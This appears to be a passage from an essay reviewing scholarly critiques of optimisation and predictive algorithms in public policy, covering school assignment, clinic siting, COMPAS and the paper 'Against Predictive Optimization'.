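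Satisfying families' preferences can leave schools segregated, as it did in San Francisco. So giving every family the same chance to apply to every school, which might be enough in an ideal city, was much less clearly enough in Boston, where a federal court had ordered desegregation in 1974.

Hitzig uses the term "normative gap" for the difference between what policymakers want and what the design is built to achieve. Better design would remove part of this objection. If officials wanted integrated schools and economists gave them a method for satisfying preferences, somebody could write a method that aimed at integration instead.

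*Distributional Preferences for Market Design* (2026) shows one way to do this. Suppose a school has two places and three applicants. The first and second in its priority order come from a rich neighbourhood and the third from a poor one. A school that wants a mixed intake can admit the first and the third, but only its stated preference for a mix justifies passing over the second. If every school's preferences meet three technical conditions, a version of deferred acceptance is the only method with all five of these properties: it respects those preferences, wastes no places, departs from the priority order only when the preferences justify it, gives families no reason to misstate their rankings, and sends no child to a school the family finds unacceptable.

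This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks economists can only maximise preference satisfaction, but it has limits. A school can choose only among the children who apply, so it cannot have a mixed intake if no poor families rank it. Someone also has to decide what mix each school should aim for, and parents who disagree about integration will disagree about that.

Hitzig also claims that mechanism design can get in the way of moral criticism and serve as a "technology of depoliticization". For instance, if a parent calls the school assignments unjust, officials might reply that nobody can gain by misstating their preferences, which would be true but would not address the complaint. This can happen even when a design does exactly what policymakers asked for, but it is not inevitable. San Francisco's school board voted to replace a method with equally good theoretical credentials once it saw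 that segregation had grown.

### Four stages and six problems

Hitzig studied one family of designs. Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues looked for problems that could arise in any use of optimisation. They divided the process of optimisation into modelling, measurement, computing and application, and named six things that can go wrong.

Two of the six, bad measurement and a faulty method of solution, are plainly defects. An example of the second is solving an easier problem and calling the answer optimal without saying how far off it might be.

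Bad measurement does more damage in an optimiser than in most other programs, because a search for the best option tends to favour options that errors make look better than they are. Laufer and colleagues describe research on investment portfolios which found that the assets with the highest expected returns had the largest measurement errors. A health ministry could have the same problem. Suppose ten clinic sites would each do exactly 100 units of good, and the ministry's estimates vary around that with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 115. The ministry will build there and get only 100 units, even though its estimates are right on average.

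A third problem is drawing the boundaries of a decision badly. A transport authority might decide how many lanes to reserve for shared cars before setting the toll, although both choices affect how many people drive. A police force might send officers wherever a program predicts crime, record more crime because more officers are there, and feed the new records back into the program. These are mostly defects too, since an authority would serve its own goals better by considering connected decisions together. But the boundaries also determine what can be questioned. A model that finds the best level for a fine treats the fine as a single number that one official controls, which leaves no room to ask whether that official should have that power.

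The other three problems are more likely to remain when an optimiser works as intended: leaving values out or putting them in the wrong part of the model, counting only some people's interests, and treating "optimal" as a justification. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a company board deciding how to use its earnings. A board of investors might put dividends first, while a board with union members might spend more on pay, and each could optimise its own objective perfectly.

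Laufer and colleagues also distinguish careless omissions from deliberate ones. A shirt company that minimises the cost of its cloth may switch to a supplier with a dangerous factory. As with the minister who had privately promised the clinics, nobody could tell from the formula alone whether the company knew about the danger. They suggest adapting the documentation that researchers already write for datasets and machine-learning models, which would help outsiders find out. Even a fully documented objective can be the wrong one, though, and they leave open which values would make an optimisation legitimate.

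### Predictions that fail on their own terms

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), the field's most forceful attack on optimisation, criticises only one kind. It coined the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then use the prediction to make a decision about that person. A college does this if it predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the best predictions, but not if it admits everyone above a certain test score or trains a program to imitate its admissions officers.

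The researchers searched 387 news articles, academic papers, reports and web pages, including pages from machine-learning contests. They found 47 possible examples and chose eight to study closely, including COMPAS and systems for hiring, lending and investigating families for child abuse. They made seven criticisms of each. The table uses their examples, and its last column describes what would happen if the system predicted its target perfectly.

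| Criticism | Example | With perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | A student likely to drop out may be moving to another city, so extra help would do little | Remains |
| It is hard to measure what matters | A health program predicted patients' costs in place of their needs | Remains |
| The training data do not match the people the system judges | In some places that use a bail tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data | Disappears |
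| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A simple model with two facts about each defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had 137 | Disappears |
| Performance differs between groups | COMPAS wrongly labelled more Black defendants high risk | The gap in errors disappears, but not the inequality behind it |
| Proper appeals would cost too much of the promised efficiency | Thousands of Dutch parents wrongly accused of benefit fraud had little recourse | Fewer errors to appeal, but people may still dispute the rule |
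| People change their behaviour to suit the system | A proposed kidney score would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys | Remains |

Several of the remaining criticisms still describe defects, because a college would want to know if its help was going to the wrong students. The kidney score may have a defect too, but it also faces an objection that doesn't depend on one. If the score led patients to neglect their health, that would undermine its aim of saving years of life. Clive Grawe complained that it would penalise people who had looked after themselves, which would apply even if nobody changed their behaviour.

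The first criticism is that a policy decision can change the outcome being predicted. Supporters of prediction often defend it by comparing some policy problems to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where a good forecast is enough because carrying one does not affect the rain. Wang and colleagues say they found no real policy problem like this. A court that sets bail by predicting who will reoffend may change who reoffends, since higher bail can itself make reoffending more likely.

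*Against Predictive Optimization* found some evidence for each of its seven criticisms in each of the eight systems it examined, but in 34 of the 56 combinations the evidence was partial or circumstantial. The paper says this often reflects secretive developers and a lack of research. That may be right, but it still leaves only 22 combinations with concrete evidence. The eight systems were also chosen because they were important and well documented, so they may not be typical of the 47 the paper identified. The evidence is good enough to justify asking developers to show that a new system avoids these problems, but not to conclude that every such system has all seven.

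The paper mainly proposes questioning developers. It treats predictive optimisation as illegitimate until the people who want to use it can justify it, and it offers 27 questions to ask them, two to five for each criticism. Where a system fails, the paper suggests alternatives such as a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

The paper argues that predictive optimisation "fails on its own terms" by not delivering the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise. It deliberately leaves out objections to whole institutions, such as calls to overhaul criminal justice, because the officials who buy a system can say that such things are beyond their control, but they cannot say the same about whether the system works. This approach is shrewd, but a developer who could answer all 27 questions would have rebutted most of the argument.

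One of the paper's examples shows which objections would remain if such a system worked. The imaginary state of West Dakota lets teenagers of any age drive if they pass a driving test and a program predicts that they are unlikely to crash. The paper lists several problems, including a model trained on the wrong data. Even with perfect predictions, teenagers from poor neighbourhoods may get fewer licences if they really do crash more. Families still cannot plan around a known driving age, and teenagers who fail may still face bullying at school. A defender could reply that fewer people die on the roads. The thesis that such systems fail on their own terms would not settle that argument.

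The paper briefly mentions objections that go further, including that these systems lack open deliberation about competing values and shift authority from public representatives to technical experts. Arvind Narayanan, a co-author, later questioned fairness tests more generally.

The definition also leaves out much of what governments optimise. The liver score fits it fairly well, because it predicts how long each patient will live. Boston's timetable and the clinic sites do not fit, because each is a single plan for everybody. Amsterdam's Smart Check does not fit either, because it looked for existing problems in welfare applications rather than predicting future ones. Even PredPol, a program that selects areas for police to patrol, falls outside the definition, because its decisions are about places.

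### Side effects and blind spots

Nissenbaum returned to the subject in 2025 with two other researchers. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, treat the side effects of optimisation as externalities, as Overdorf's team had, but ask how to bring them into the objective. A simplified version of their formula is

minimise (cost by the organisation's own goals) + γ × (harm to outsiders) − δ × (benefit to outsiders)

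where γ and δ set how much outsiders count. They add ideas from systems thinking, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another over time, because a small side effect can feed on itself. They also divide an organisation into four layers, from daily operations to long-term strategy, to help decide where to deal with each side effect.

Their main example is a company that gives its staff fixed times to visit the water cooler, so that nobody wastes time in a queue. The plan shortens the wait but stops people from chatting, which hurts morale and the exchange of ideas. To correct this, the researchers add a penalty for each pair of colleagues who get different times and a benefit for each pair who get the same one.

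Nokhiz and colleagues trace side effects to ignorance, error or a focus on short-term interests, all of which they call "subpar practices". This implies that an organisation with better practices would avoid most side effects. The explanation fits the water cooler example, where the managers would probably be glad to know that their plan was hurting the company.

But the correction counts a conversation only for what it adds to productivity. An employee who likes talking to friends would still have a complaint, because the company's goal has not changed. Similarly, in Boston, if the district had included childcare costs in its objective, it would have measured its savings more accurately. But someone would still have had to choose γ, the weight on a dollar lost by a parent compared with a dollar saved by the district, and parents could have disputed that choice.

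Ben Green and Salomé Viljoen take almost the opposite view in *Algorithmic Realism* (2020), where they blame the way computer scientists are trained to think. They compare it to legal formalism, the belief that judges can decide cases by applying neutral rules. In the early twentieth century, American legal realists replied that the rules left judges with political choices, and that courts should pay attention to the practical effects of their decisions. Green and Viljoen see a similar formalism when computing researchers treat their methods as neutral and universal, and consider only what fits inside the model. They want computer scientists to acknowledge the politics of their work, consider what lies outside the model, and adapt their methods to each setting.

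Better data would not answer this objection, because a program can work perfectly on a problem its designers framed too narrowly. The proposal's weakness is that it gives less guidance about what to do next. A realist would ask the health ministry why it has money for only two clinics, and what happens in Dean when someone without a car falls ill. Those are good questions, but if there is no more money, the minister still has to choose between shortening the average journey and shortening the longest one.

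### Has the field neglected optimisation?

Several of these researchers suggest that the field has paid too little attention to optimisation. Overdorf's team said so in 2018. In 2023, Laufer and colleagues called for a "similar line of inquiry" to the one already under way into machine learning and datasets. In 2025, Nokhiz and colleagues wrote that machine learning and AI researchers did not widely discuss externalities. These are judgements by people in the field, not counts of its papers, and each team had some reason to stress the gap its own work would fill. The word "neglected" in the title of Laufer and colleagues' paper refers mainly to people who use optimisation without weighing its effects, not to other researchers.

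Optimisation looks like a minority interest within the field, but papers at the field's own conference are evidence that it has not been ignored. Kulynych and his co-authors presented their protective technologies there in 2020, the same year as Green and Viljoen's paper. A 2021 paper there connected machine learning with mechanism design, and the papers by Laufer's and Wang's teams followed in 2023. In 2026 the conference included work on the trade-off between a decision-maker's goals and group fairness. Kasy and Abebe also asked in 2020 who gets to choose an algorithm's objective.

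One could go further and say that the field has studied little else, because machine learning is itself a form of optimisation. To fit a straight line to some data, for example, a program looks for the slope m and intercept b that

minimise the sum of (y − mx − b)² over every data point (x, y)

More complex models also learn by minimising some measure of error. Requiring a model to have equal error rates across races adds a constraint to this optimisation problem. On this view, the large literature on fair machine learning is already about optimisation, and its lessons about trade-offs should carry over to public policy.

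Many papers on fairness, accountability and transparency deal with optimisation, but the objective is usually to predict accurately, and accurate predictions do not settle what to do with them. Choosing how to measure error involves values, as Laufer and colleagues point out, but it rarely settles policy questions such as who gets a clinic.

Other disciplines have a better claim to have studied these problems first. Operations research, the study of how to plan complex activities, has long had models that minimise the longest journey. Welfare economists were writing about externalities a century ago, and they developed the social welfare functions that AI tax planners now use. Dimitris Bertsimas, who led the work on Boston's timetable, had earlier co-written *The Price of Fairness* (2011), so ignorance of fair objectives does not explain why the Boston plan failed.

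These disciplines have said less about how a government should choose among such objectives, and about what people who lose out can do. Laufer and colleagues note that research on optimisation mostly concerns methods for solving problems, and often assumes that someone has already defined and measured the relevant quantities. A FAT researcher who proposed minimising the longest journey as a fairer way to site clinics would be repeating an idea that is decades old. FAT research can add more by asking how Dean's residents would find out that the ministry had considered that option, and who would have to tell them why the ministry rejected it.
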